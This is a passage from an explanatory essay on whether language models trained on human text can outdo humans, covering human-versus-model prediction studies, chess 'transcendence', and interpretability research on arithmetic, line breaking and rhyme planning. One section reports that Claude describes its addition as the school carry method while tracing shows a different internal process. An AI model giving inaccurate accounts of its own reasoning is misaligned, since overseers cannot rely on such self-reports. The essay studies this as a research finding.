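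Christiano asked how models get their most useful abilities. A model might work something out, such as the factors of 8633, in order to predict what a person will write. Or it might predict the steps a person would write out, and reach the right answer through that person's reasoning. He suggested comparing a model's direct forecast of a news story with its prediction of a person reasoning about that story step by step. If the second forecast is better, a good part of the model's ability depends on steps it has copied from people. Christiano expected each forecast to be better in some respects, because a model has learned a great deal about news stories that no person knows. Only the direct forecast counts as unaided in the sense used here.

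The reviewer also said the question had become academic by 2024, because developers no longer trained models on human text alone. This is largely true of chatbots. If a chatbot does something no person can do, the cause may be reinforcement learning, whose scores have no obvious connection with human ability. The question is still open for base models, and for abilities a chatbot had before post-training.

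### Do people predict text better than models?

For a while, published comparisons favoured people. A 2020 presentation by Steve Omohundro listed a perplexity of about 12 for people and 20.5 for GPT-3. Perplexity is two to the power of the average loss in bits, so a predictor that gives 21 possible next tokens equal probability has a perplexity of 21. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) traced the figure of 12 to a 2017 study by Shen and colleagues, in which people rated sentences from 0 to 3 for how human they looked, rather than predicting text. The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings and perplexities of some weak language models, then extended it far beyond their data to where human sentences would lie. OpenAI had also published a human perplexity of 1 to 2 for a test called LAMBADA, without giving a source.

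Shlegeris and colleagues instead had people do the model's task. The 60 participants were staff and advisers of the researchers' laboratory, Redwood Research, and members of a Facebook group, and were paid 30 dollars an hour. Each worked through a random passage from a collection of web pages, guessing the token they thought most likely to come next and then seeing the right one before guessing again. They made 18,530 guesses. The researchers excluded the 6.3 per cent of cases in which the right answer was a token that participants could not enter, such as a line break.

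The players were right 29 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-3 was right 56 per cent of the time on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, did better than every player. Practice made little difference. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

The models might have had an unfair advantage if they had seen the passages in training. To check, Shlegeris and colleagues tested three of them on another collection, where they knew which texts the developers had held back from training. GPT-Neo-125M got 48.1 per cent right on text from its training set and 48.3 per cent on the held-back text, and the two larger models showed equally small differences. Memory for particular passages therefore explains very little of the gap.

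A more serious worry is that the players had not studied how text is divided into tokens, many of which are not whole words. When the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words, 62 per cent of the total, the gap shrank considerably. Some of the original gap may have come from the unfamiliar format. But the filter also removed many rare names, and the models have a real advantage in knowing which names are common. The data can't separate the two explanations.

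Two other comparisons used words. Goldstein and colleagues (2022) had 50 people predict the transcript of a podcast, and their combined accuracy was 28 per cent, against 36 per cent for GPT-2. This lead is much smaller than GPT-3's and comes from a small amount of spoken language. In 1997, Owens and colleagues had eight people fill in missing words. They were right 26 per cent of the time, although they could also see the words after the gap.

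Training scores a model's whole list of probabilities, most of which accuracy on the first guess leaves out. A model's perplexity is easy to compute, but no one can write down fifty thousand probabilities for each word. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore reconstructed people's probabilities from simple comparisons. A player saw the beginning of a passage and two tokens, one that really came next and one that the small version of GPT-2 had generated. The player chose one of eleven values between 1 and 99 per cent as the probability that the first of the two was real. Someone who answers 80 per cent considers the first token four times as likely as the second.

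Such ratios are enough to work out a probability. Suppose that only "mat", "floor" and "couch" could follow "The cat sat on the", and that a player thought "floor" half as likely as "mat" and "couch" a quarter as likely. Her probability for "mat" would be 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57 per cent. In general, if *h* stands for a person's probabilities and *y* for the correct token,

$$h(y) = \left( \sum_{x} \frac{h(x)}{h(y)} \right)^{-1}$$

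where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Unlikely tokens hardly affect it, so the researchers drew only about ten alternatives for each passage from GPT-2 and weighted the answers to correct for this selection. In all they used 1,640 comparisons on 120 passages. People's estimated perplexity came out higher, and so worse, than that of GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters.

This estimate of human perplexity is much less secure than the accuracy figures. It assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities. With so few alternatives per passage, it tends to understate perplexity, which favours the players, but the scoring worked against them. Some found the rules hard to follow, and the method severely penalises overconfidence, even in players with a good feel for the language. The researchers attribute part of the high figure to poor calibration, meaning that people's stated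 percentages don't match how often they are right. They claim only that there is reasonable evidence that human perplexity is high.

All these models are very old, and no larger trial of this kind seems to have followed. Base models have since become much better at prediction while people presumably have not, so the gap on ordinary web text has almost certainly grown. This may not be true of chatbots after post-training.

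The players had not written the texts they were predicting, so the experiments do not show that a model can write better than the writers. GPT-2 wrote much less coherently than most people. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, and much of what helps with prediction is of no interest to anyone. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post gave the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". A person testing a model's knowledge would check whether it continues with "Kenya", but the prediction of "rainy" counts just as much toward the loss. Small models were already better than people at the prediction task they were trained on, but this was little indication of whether they could do anything useful.

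### Averaging out the writers' mistakes

A model can also outperform the people it imitates because those people make different mistakes. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) derives five ways an imitator can do this, the first of which relies on noise in people's answers.

Imagine a chess position with seven legal moves. Many players each find the best move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise pick one of the other six at random. A model trained on their games gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each of the others 0.1. If the software picks moves in proportion to these probabilities, it plays exactly as well as the players do, but if it always picks the most likely move, it plays the best move every time.

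A setting called temperature covers the range between these two. At temperature 1, the software uses the probabilities as they are. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales them to add up to one, which raises the best move in the example from 40 to 73 per cent. Close to zero, it almost always takes the top choice, which amounts to a vote among the players.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when such a vote helps. They use the word "transcendence" for cases in which a model earns a higher average reward than the best of the people, or experts, who produced its data:

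$$R(\hat{f}) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

Here $\hat{f}$ is the trained model, $f_i$ is the *i*-th expert, and *R* is the average reward. If all the experts face the same situations equally often, a perfectly trained model at temperature 1 earns the average of their rewards, which can't exceed the best expert's reward. In this setting, the model can outperform the best expert only at a lower temperature.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers only to predict the next character in text records of games from Lichess, a free chess website. The models received no rules, pictures of the board or player ratings. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five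 attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. At temperature 1, they did not surpass the players they were trained on. Most of the improvement came from a few positions. For the weakest model, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one bad blunder, and that a low temperature, which acts like a vote among the players, removes the blunder because most of them would not have made it.

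The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not get past 1500. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data were not diverse enough. In positions that occurred often, moves varied most in the games of players below 1000 and least in the set that went up to 1500. They say that a 1000 player resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that this doesn't hold between 1500 and 2000. Stronger players tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote doesn't remove them. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from three sets of games and from positions common enough to compare, which excludes most of the middle of a game.

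A commenter on Yudkowsky's post, titotal, had predicted that a model trained on human chess games would lose badly to Stockfish however large it became, because it would learn how people play, not how to win. This experiment partly supports that prediction. Even at its best, the model trained on players rated below 1000 was more likely to lose than to win against Stockfish's lowest level. Averaging brings out the best of what the players already do, but it can't produce a move that hardly any of them would consider. Zhang and colleagues also state that they have no evidence of new abstract reasoning.

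Later work has described two more ways a model can outperform its sources. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional people and places. They then simulated experts who wrote short paragraphs about it, some of them false, trained existing language models on the paragraphs, and tested whether the models could complete the facts. In the simplest version, each expert was right about only 20 per cent of the facts and made errors independently of the others. With 100 such experts, the model answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly, because the right answer was the only one on which many experts agreed.

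Real experts share misconceptions, so Abreu and colleagues also tried experts with different specialities. A model can then do well by following whoever knows the subject, provided that people write mostly about what they know. For two experts *a* and *b*, the requirement is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

where *r* is an expert's reward on question *x* and *g* is the probability that a text about *x* comes from that expert. In words, whoever writes more about a subject must on the whole also be the one who is better at it. When the experts mostly kept to their specialities and there were enough of them, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, although each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts. This is probably how chatbots come to know more law than a chemist and more chemistry than a lawyer. It makes them broader than any one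 person without giving them a single fact that nobody knew.

The hardest version asked questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know who employs a certain woman and another where that company has its head office, and the question would be which city her employer is based in. The model had to name the city without writing down the intermediate step. It got 34 per cent of such questions right after training on 80,000 examples of two-step questions that a single expert could answer, and 37 per cent when the single facts also appeared in varied wording. Simple shortcuts, such as naming the most common city, achieve about 20 per cent. When the model could write down the intermediate step, its accuracy rose above 60 per cent. So the model can combine knowledge from different people to some extent without a chain of thought, but not reliably, even when it has learned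 nearly all the single facts.

None of this explains much about base64 or four-digit multiplication. Sources rarely disagree about a base64 encoding or a product, so there is little noise to average out. Knowing which author is the expert wouldn't help either when the string or product is new. The model has to do the conversion or multiplication itself, as with the factors of 8633.

### Rewarded abilities and learnable ones

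The list of primes also shows that a model may have little chance of learning an ability even when training would reward it heavily. The table gives the loss on the first prime for a predictor that gets no information from the product.

| Digits in each prime | Primes of that length | Possible pairs | Loss on the first prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 210 | 4.4 bits |
| 3 | 143 | 10,153 | 7.2 bits |
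| 4 | 1,061 | 562,330 | 10.1 bits |
| 100 | about 4 × 10⁹⁷ | about 8 × 10¹⁹⁴ | about 324 bits |

The longer the primes, the more a model would gain by factoring their products. A model could memorize the 210 products in the top row. But those in the bottom row far outnumber the atoms in the universe, and the best known methods need an enormous amount of computing to factor even one of them, so no model is going to acquire the ability that would bring the largest gain in the table.

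Learning also depends on partial success, because training keeps going in a direction only if the predictions improve along the way. With two-digit primes, a rough sense of size already reduces the loss, and a better one reduces it further. With a good hash function, a nearly correct method of reversing it predicts no better than a random guess, so training has no series of small improvements to follow. Learning also depends on how common the text is. A few lists of primes among trillions of tokens contribute almost nothing to the total loss, and a network of limited size will lower it more by learning something else, which is the economy of resources that Kulveit had in mind.

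*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about the dangers of AI, makes the same distinction. It says that training a model to predict humans is enough, in principle, for the model to surpass them, and that whether present architectures, training methods and data are sufficient is a separate question. The answer, drafted in early 2025, was that models did not look quite good enough yet. A later note adds that some had begun to do new mathematical work and to outperform human mathematicians in some ways. Those models had also gone through a great deal of reinforcement learning, so they are poor evidence about prediction alone.

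Base64 and hashes make a cleaner comparison. Programs produce both, both look like gibberish to a reader, and both are common on the web. Training rewards a model for recovering the original text from either one. Models have learned to decode Base64, which can be learned a few characters at a time, but they can at most memorize the hashes they have seen.

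## By what steps does a model calculate internally?

Training can produce a network that decodes base64 or multiplies four-digit numbers, but it doesn't produce a description of how the network does it, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. In one respect their job is easier than a psychologist's, because anyone who has a model's parameters can record every number the network computes during a forward pass, change some of them and let the pass continue. These numbers, called activations, include the vectors above each token and the outputs of neurons, the small units inside the feedforward sublayers. Even a modest model has several hundred thousand unlabelled neurons.

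### Reading a value and changing it

A researcher who suspects that a network counts the characters in a line can run it on thousands of lines and record the activations. She can then fit a formula, called a probe, that predicts the count from the activations. If the probe also predicts the count on new lines, the activations contain the count in some form.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) fitted a probe of this kind to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. The probe accounted for 98.5 per cent of the variation, even though it was based on the wrong assumption that the network stores the count along a straight line. The network arranges the counts along a curve. A probe can also succeed when the rest of the network doesn't use the information that the probe finds.

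A causal intervention tests whether the network uses information found in its activations. In an ablation, the researcher sets some activations to zero or to their average and checks which answers get worse. Activation patching is more specific, because it inserts activations saved from one prompt into a run on another. Suppose the researcher takes the vector above "36" from a run on "36 + 59" and puts it in place of the vector above "21" in a run on "21 + 59". If the answer changes from 80 to 95, that vector carries the first number into the rest of the calculation.

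Probing and intervention can lead to quite different conclusions about the same task. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Anthropic's researchers showed Claude short passages without telling it which language they were in. Claude had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the text, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. For a Spanish passage, the researchers could read "Spanish" from the activations in all four tasks. When they replaced this representation with the one for "French", Claude called the language French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the text in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence in the middle of the passage. The results were similar across eight passages.

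Reading the activations would have suggested that all four tasks depended on this representation, but only two did. The network must still use some information about the language to continue in Spanish, but that information evidently comes from elsewhere.

Interventions can mislead too. Ablating a component may show that it matters without showing what it does, and a large enough change can push the network into a state it would never reach by itself. Experiments are most convincing when researchers predict the model's new answer before changing a single quantity.

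### Adding 36 and 59

Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret one at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network, with 30 million units, to imitate the feedforward sublayers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only a few of these units, called features, are active at once. Features often respond to something recognisable, such as numbers ending in 6. The researchers then traced which features influenced which others on the way to an answer. This tracing describes the second network, so they treated the results as hypotheses and tested them by intervening in Claude itself.

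For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the tracing suggested that Claude went from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". A single forward pass can therefore include an intermediate result that never appears in the output.

For the addition prompt "calc: 36+59=", the tracing showed two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum. In it, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path determines only the last digit. In it, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

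The model needs both paths to get the answer, because the estimate is off by three and the last digit alone would fit 5, 15, 25 and so on. Together they determine the answer as long as the estimate is off by less than five. The school method adds 6 and 9 to get 15 and carries the 1 to the tens, but the model doesn't need to carry because its estimate already covers the tens.

The step from 6 and 9 to 5 works like a lookup table, because Claude has memorised the sums of single digits, as most people have. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced this conversation too and found the same features as for the sum alone. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arises because a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to add because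 training adjusts the network until it predicts sums correctly. A model's account of its own arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of its method, and the same is presumably true of its account of how it decodes base64.

The feature for 6 and 9 also responds in texts that contain no written sum. In one table of astronomical measurements, a measurement began at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number, its end time, was likely to be 45. In another text, a list of references cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995, the year Claude predicted. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Memory for written sums such as "36 + 59 = 95" can't explain this, because 1959 doesn't occur in the citation. The network has a component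 for adding last digits and uses it in texts where a sum helps predict what comes next.

Claude can also use a sum as an intermediate step. When it is given "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the output towards 9 by default. But other features, which respond to the form of the expression, trigger a multiplication, and Claude answers 27.

Lindsey and colleagues chose these results because they are among the method's clearest. They say that tracing gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those accounts capture only a small part of what the network does.

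### A helix or a bag of heuristics?

Claude's parameters are secret, so outside researchers have mostly studied addition in older open-weight models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three of them on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent.

All three networks represent a number partly by its size, along a straight line, and partly by its position on several circles. A point that moves along a line while it goes round a circle traces a helix, like the thread of a screw. The formula for a number *a* has nine terms:

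$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

Each cosine-sine pair works like a dial with *T* positions. To add two numbers, the network can start with the hand at the first number's angle and turn it by the second number's angle. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm, a name from earlier work on much smaller networks. For 36 and 59, the dials give the following results.

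| Positions on the dial | 36 | 59 | After turning | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | The sum ends in 95 |

The dial with 100 positions would be enough for this sum if it were perfectly precise. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the dial with ten positions, they are 36 degrees apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that accuracy is also why the models do not just add lengths along the line, and compare this to people calculating with decimal digits rather than slide rules.

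To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers replaced the model's vector for the first number, *a*, with one rebuilt from only the helix's nine terms. The real vector raised the correct answer's score by 8.34, and the rebuilt one raised it by 7.21. A vector rebuilt from nine powers of *a* raised it by only 3.09. Fitting the helix to the numbers in a shuffled order produced no such effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit anything.

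They could also say roughly where each step happens. GPT-J has 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last position. Feedforward sublayers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those from 19 to 27 turn it into a score for each possible answer. What they could not isolate is the turning itself. They suppose that the network uses identities such as

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

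but they did not find this calculation in the network.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had concluded instead that the models they studied do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern. They examined individual neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models during addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Their main example is 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of all the answers in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. No single neuron picks out 158, but many of them raise its score a little, so it ends up with the highest score.

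In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons per layer were enough to produce most of the correct answers, and 91 per cent of these neurons fitted one of the heuristics the researchers had defined. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy fell more on the problems to which it applied than on others. On average it fell by 29 points, from 95 per cent, as one would expect if several other heuristics still supported the right answer. Switching off the neurons for all the heuristics that applied to a particular problem reduced accuracy much more. The problems that the model got wrong had slightly more neurons that should have applied, but together these gave less support to the correct answer.

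Both studies found that attention moves the numbers to the last position, that feedforward sublayers in the second half of the network produce the answer, and that a small fraction of the neurons accounts for most of the performance. Neither found the school method or a store of complete sums. Their descriptions also overlap. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be taking its input from the dial with two positions, and one that responds to results in a certain range could be taking its input from the line. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs of GPT-J's important neurons as sums of waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, and these modelled inputs gave about 75 per cent of the performance of the real ones.

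The two groups disagree about whether the parts amount to an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues accept that networks use periodic features of numbers, but say these are only part of a larger and less orderly mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark see the Clock as evidence that training on ordinary text produces real mathematical algorithms, though they allow that it may be one method among several. In Llama 3.1, the most accurate model they tested, the helix for the sum had less influence than in the others.

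The Clock is an incomplete explanation because no one has found the step in GPT-J that turns the dials. A collection of neurons that each handle some of the cases could build the helix for the sum, and both descriptions would then be right at different levels of detail. The helix is a good account of how these models represent numbers for addition, but how they combine the numbers is still unknown. The account is also less convincing outside addition. When the task was to multiply by 1.5, or to divide by 5 and drop the remainder, the helix explained the models' behaviour less well than a general-purpose summary of the activations did.

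Claude's two paths partly resemble both accounts, since one works with rough ranges and the other gives an exact last digit. A network could find that digit by turning a ten-position dial or by looking it up in a table of 100 entries, and its answers would be the same. Base64 raises the same ambiguity, because a model may work with the bits or translate each group of symbols from memory. Intervening on the model's internal state could help to settle which it does. In "Q2F0", a single bit distinguishes "Cat" from "Cet". If the model represents that bit separately, changing it should change only the middle letter, but if it recognises the group as a whole, there may be no such bit to change.

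Models that have learned only arithmetic are easier to explain. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out the algorithms it used. They then copied the relevant parts into a larger model and trained it mostly on subtraction. The larger model used the copied parts for both addition and subtraction. So a transformer can contain an addition algorithm that people can follow from start to finish. A model trained on web pages may not learn one, because it has to use its limited capacity for everything else it learns too.

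### Fitting a word on a line

Breaking lines is a purer case of next-token prediction than adding, because many documents in the training text have a fixed line width, so nobody has to pose a problem. Gurnee and colleagues studied this by wrapping prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku put its line breaks in the right places with high probability, whatever the width.

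In the paper's main example, the line width is 50 characters, the current line has reached 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With the space before it and the full stop after it, the word needs ten characters but only eight remain, so the next token should be a line break. The text has no marked margin, so the network has to compute the current line's length, the maximum line length, and the length of the next word.

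The model learns the length of each token in training and stores it in the token's first vector. Several attention heads in the first layer use these lengths to estimate the length of the line. Each head does this roughly by counting the tokens since the last line break, multiplying by four, the average length of a token, and adding a correction if the tokens were unusually long or short. Five heads in the first layer together account for 93 per cent of the variation in the line's true length. Adding heads from the second layer, eleven in all, raises this to 97 per cent.

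The vectors for the counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve that lies almost entirely in six of the thousands of available dimensions. The curve keeps neighbouring counts apart without making the vectors larger. On a straight line, either neighbouring counts would be so close together that noise could confuse them, or the largest counts would need enormous vectors. Ten features each respond to a stretch of the curve, such as the counts between 35 and 55 or between 45 and 65. The stretches widen as the count rises, so the network distinguishes short lengths more finely than long ones.

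At each earlier line break, the model uses a similar curve to represent the width of the line that ended there. Certain attention heads compare the current character count with this width by rotating one curve against the other. A head normally attends strongly to an earlier token when the vectors at the two positions match after a transformation. Here the transformation matches a count to a slightly larger width, so the head attends to the earlier line break just when the current line is nearly full. Several heads with different offsets can together distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, which a single head could not do.

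Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the likely next word along almost perpendicular directions. A single flat boundary can therefore separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. For "aluminum", eight characters remain and the word needs ten, so the case falls on the line-break side of the boundary.

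Two interventions support this account. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the six dimensions that hold the count, Claude's predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. When they replaced the activations for a count of 42 with the average activations for other counts, they could change whether Claude broke the line.

They also used the explanation to predict a mistake. Some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to the string "@@", which marks the start of a section in a listing of code changes. They therefore expected that inserting "@@" into the prose would disrupt the count, and it made Claude much less likely to break the line at "aluminum". Most of 180 other two-character insertions had only a moderate effect. The few that disrupted the prediction were mostly programming symbols, and they tended to draw the same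 heads away from the line break. This error would have been hard to predict from the model's behaviour alone, so it is some of the best evidence for the mechanism.

All this computation helps set the probability of one token, and the character count is only approximate. More flexible probes on an early layer were off by about five characters on average. The study also does not explain how Claude determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length, or how it handles a next word made of several tokens.

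The researchers first used only probes and patching, without features, and made no progress. They had trained probes for quantities that the network does not keep separately, and had looked for the line width in the wrong places. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't compute something.

### The middle digits of a product

Llama 2 got the first digit of 592 × 392 right and the last digit wrong. A person would find this odd, because the last digit only requires multiplying 2 by 2, while the first depends on the size of the whole product. Llama 2 reads each digit as a separate token, so the error can't come from grouping digits into larger tokens. But the first digit is easy to estimate by rounding, since 600 × 400 is 240,000, and the true product, 232,064, also starts with 2.

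Finding the last digit of a product takes only a trivial multiplication, but the network also has to apply it at the right place in the answer. To do so, it must have determined how long the answer is and that only the last digits of the two numbers now matter. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo found in 2024 that Llama 2 did better on the last digit when they supplied all the earlier digits of the answer. For products of two five-digit numbers, the average probability it assigned to the correct last digit rose from 0.13 to 0.43. This suggests that the model had some of the necessary knowledge but often failed to use it.

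The middle digits are harder for anyone. Counting places from the right and starting at zero, the digit $p_k$ of a product comes from

$$s_k = c_k + \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j, \qquad p_k = s_k \bmod 10, \qquad c_{k+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{s_k}{10} \right\rfloor$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are digits of the two numbers and $c_k$ is the carry. For 592 × 392, this gives:

| Place | Products of digits | Carry | Total | Digit |
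|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2×2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Tens | 9×2 + 2×9 | 0 | 36 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 5×2 + 9×9 + 2×3 | 3 | 100 | 0 |
| Thousands | 5×9 + 9×3 | 10 | 82 | 2 |
| Ten thousands | 5×3 | 8 | 23 | 3 |
| Hundred thousands | none | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In multiplication, the hundreds digit of the answer depends on every digit of both numbers, though only in certain pairs, and on a carry from the right. The estimate that works for the first digit doesn't help here. Addition is easier because each place combines only two digits and the carry is never more than 1.

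*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compared two ways of training small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. Models trained only on problems and answers stayed below 1 per cent accuracy. The other method, called implicit chain of thought, started with examples that included the written working between the problem and the answer. The researchers gradually removed this working during training, until the model had to give the answer without writing any steps. It then made almost no errors.

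The researchers examined this model's internals and found that attention heads at earlier positions in the sequence combine pairs of digits and store information about their products. When the model reaches a digit of the answer, other heads collect the products needed to compute it. The model thus uses the vectors at earlier tokens somewhat as a person uses the written lines of a long multiplication. Models trained in the ordinary way had not learned to connect positions like this.

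The architecture could therefore represent the solution, but training on answers alone didn't produce it. The ordinary models learned the easier digits and then stopped improving. This fits the earlier point that training needs partial successes to build on. A network that finds one of the products for a middle digit, but not the others or the carry, predicts that digit hardly better than before. When the working is written out, training rewards each product separately. The researchers got a similar improvement without written working by adding a training signal for the running total.

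*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the long-range dependencies in multiplication to the way people write it down. If the products of digits are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication needs only neighbouring entries, and a network built around such a grid needs only 321 parameters. The paper criticises other researchers for starting from the transformer and asking why it fails, instead of starting from the task. This is a fair point about multiplication, and it shows that a problem can be hard in one format and easy in another. But a language model receives its problems as a row of tokens, so it still has to connect tokens that are far apart.

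GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, which are trained on general text, multiply four-digit numbers almost perfectly unaided, so the results for small models also don't mean that models trained this way can't multiply. The larger models' training material is far more varied and probably includes many written-out calculations, which could have a similar effect to the vanishing steps. Their accuracy alone doesn't show whether they also store partial products.

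### Results that the network needs later

Storing a product for a later digit is a simple form of preparation. Networks also prepare for words several tokens away. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. The researchers had expected the network to write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

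These features influenced the rest of the line. The "rabbit" feature made a comparison more likely, which helped produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed it, Claude wrote a line leading to "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended the line with that word in 70 per cent of cases. One poem about nature's symphony, for example, ended with the world "wet and green". The intervention worked only at the line break, which suggests that the network chooses the rhyme there. The researchers found such features in only about half the poems they examined, perhaps because Claude does not always plan or because the method missed some planned words.

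The 2026 workspace study found the same thing with another method and a newer model. After "The soldier marched into the night", the activations pointed to "fight" as the upcoming rhyme. Replacing "fight" with "light" in the activations changed the line's ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

Ye, Xu, Li and Allen-Zhu found a different kind of preparation in *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1* (2024). They trained small transformers from scratch on invented school math problems in which some quantities depend on others. A problem might give the number of bags in each classroom and the number of books in each bag, along with several irrelevant facts, before the question. Even before the question appeared, the researchers could use a probe to read from the network which quantities depended on which, whereas people usually start from the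 question and work back to what they need. After the question appeared, but before the model had written its first step, probing also showed which quantities the answer required.

Much of this work would be wasted on any one problem, since most of the dependencies are irrelevant to the question. Doing it early still makes sense because a transformer processes each token using only the tokens before it. The vectors computed for the facts cannot change once the question arrives, so they must already contain whatever they will contribute to the answer. The evidence comes mainly from probes, so it is weaker than the evidence on rhymes. The models were also trained only on this kind of text, so the finding may not apply to a general chatbot.

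*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* looked for intermediate results in large general models. The researchers measured how a small change in the activations at each layer affects the probability of every token, now or later in the text, and averaged this over a thousand prompts. This gave them a list, for any activation, of the words it tends to make more likely. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the activations changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 factual questions of this type, such replacements produced the expected new answer 54 per cent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

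The researchers compare these representations to a workspace, a small store of results that many parts of the network can use. According to Anthropic's summary, when the researchers kept Claude from using the workspace, it still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its more complex abilities. Line breaking doesn't seem to use the workspace. When Claude was only continuing wrapped text, the lists contained almost no numbers, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the lists, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. So the network uses one form of the count to break lines and produces another to report the count. This extra step could fail on its own, which may help explain why models count poorly.

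When Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7" without writing any working, the intermediate results appeared in the order a person would calculate them. The number 21 reached the top of the list a little over 70 per cent of the way through the network. The number 42 followed about eight per cent of the network's depth later, and 49 only in the last layers. Patching confirmed that the network used these values at these depths. The method is less reliable for numbers than this example suggests. In another experiment, replacing one number word with another often failed to change the answer, perhaps because the network does some of its arithmetic in a form that the lists don't capture. But where the steps are visible, each one takes up part of the network's depth, and a single pass has a limited number of layers.

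## How much can a model compute before it writes anything?

One run through GPT-3's 96 layers involves about 350 billion multiplications and additions. Nearly all of these happen in parallel, because they don't depend on each other's results. A network's width is the amount of work it can do at once, and its serial depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another.

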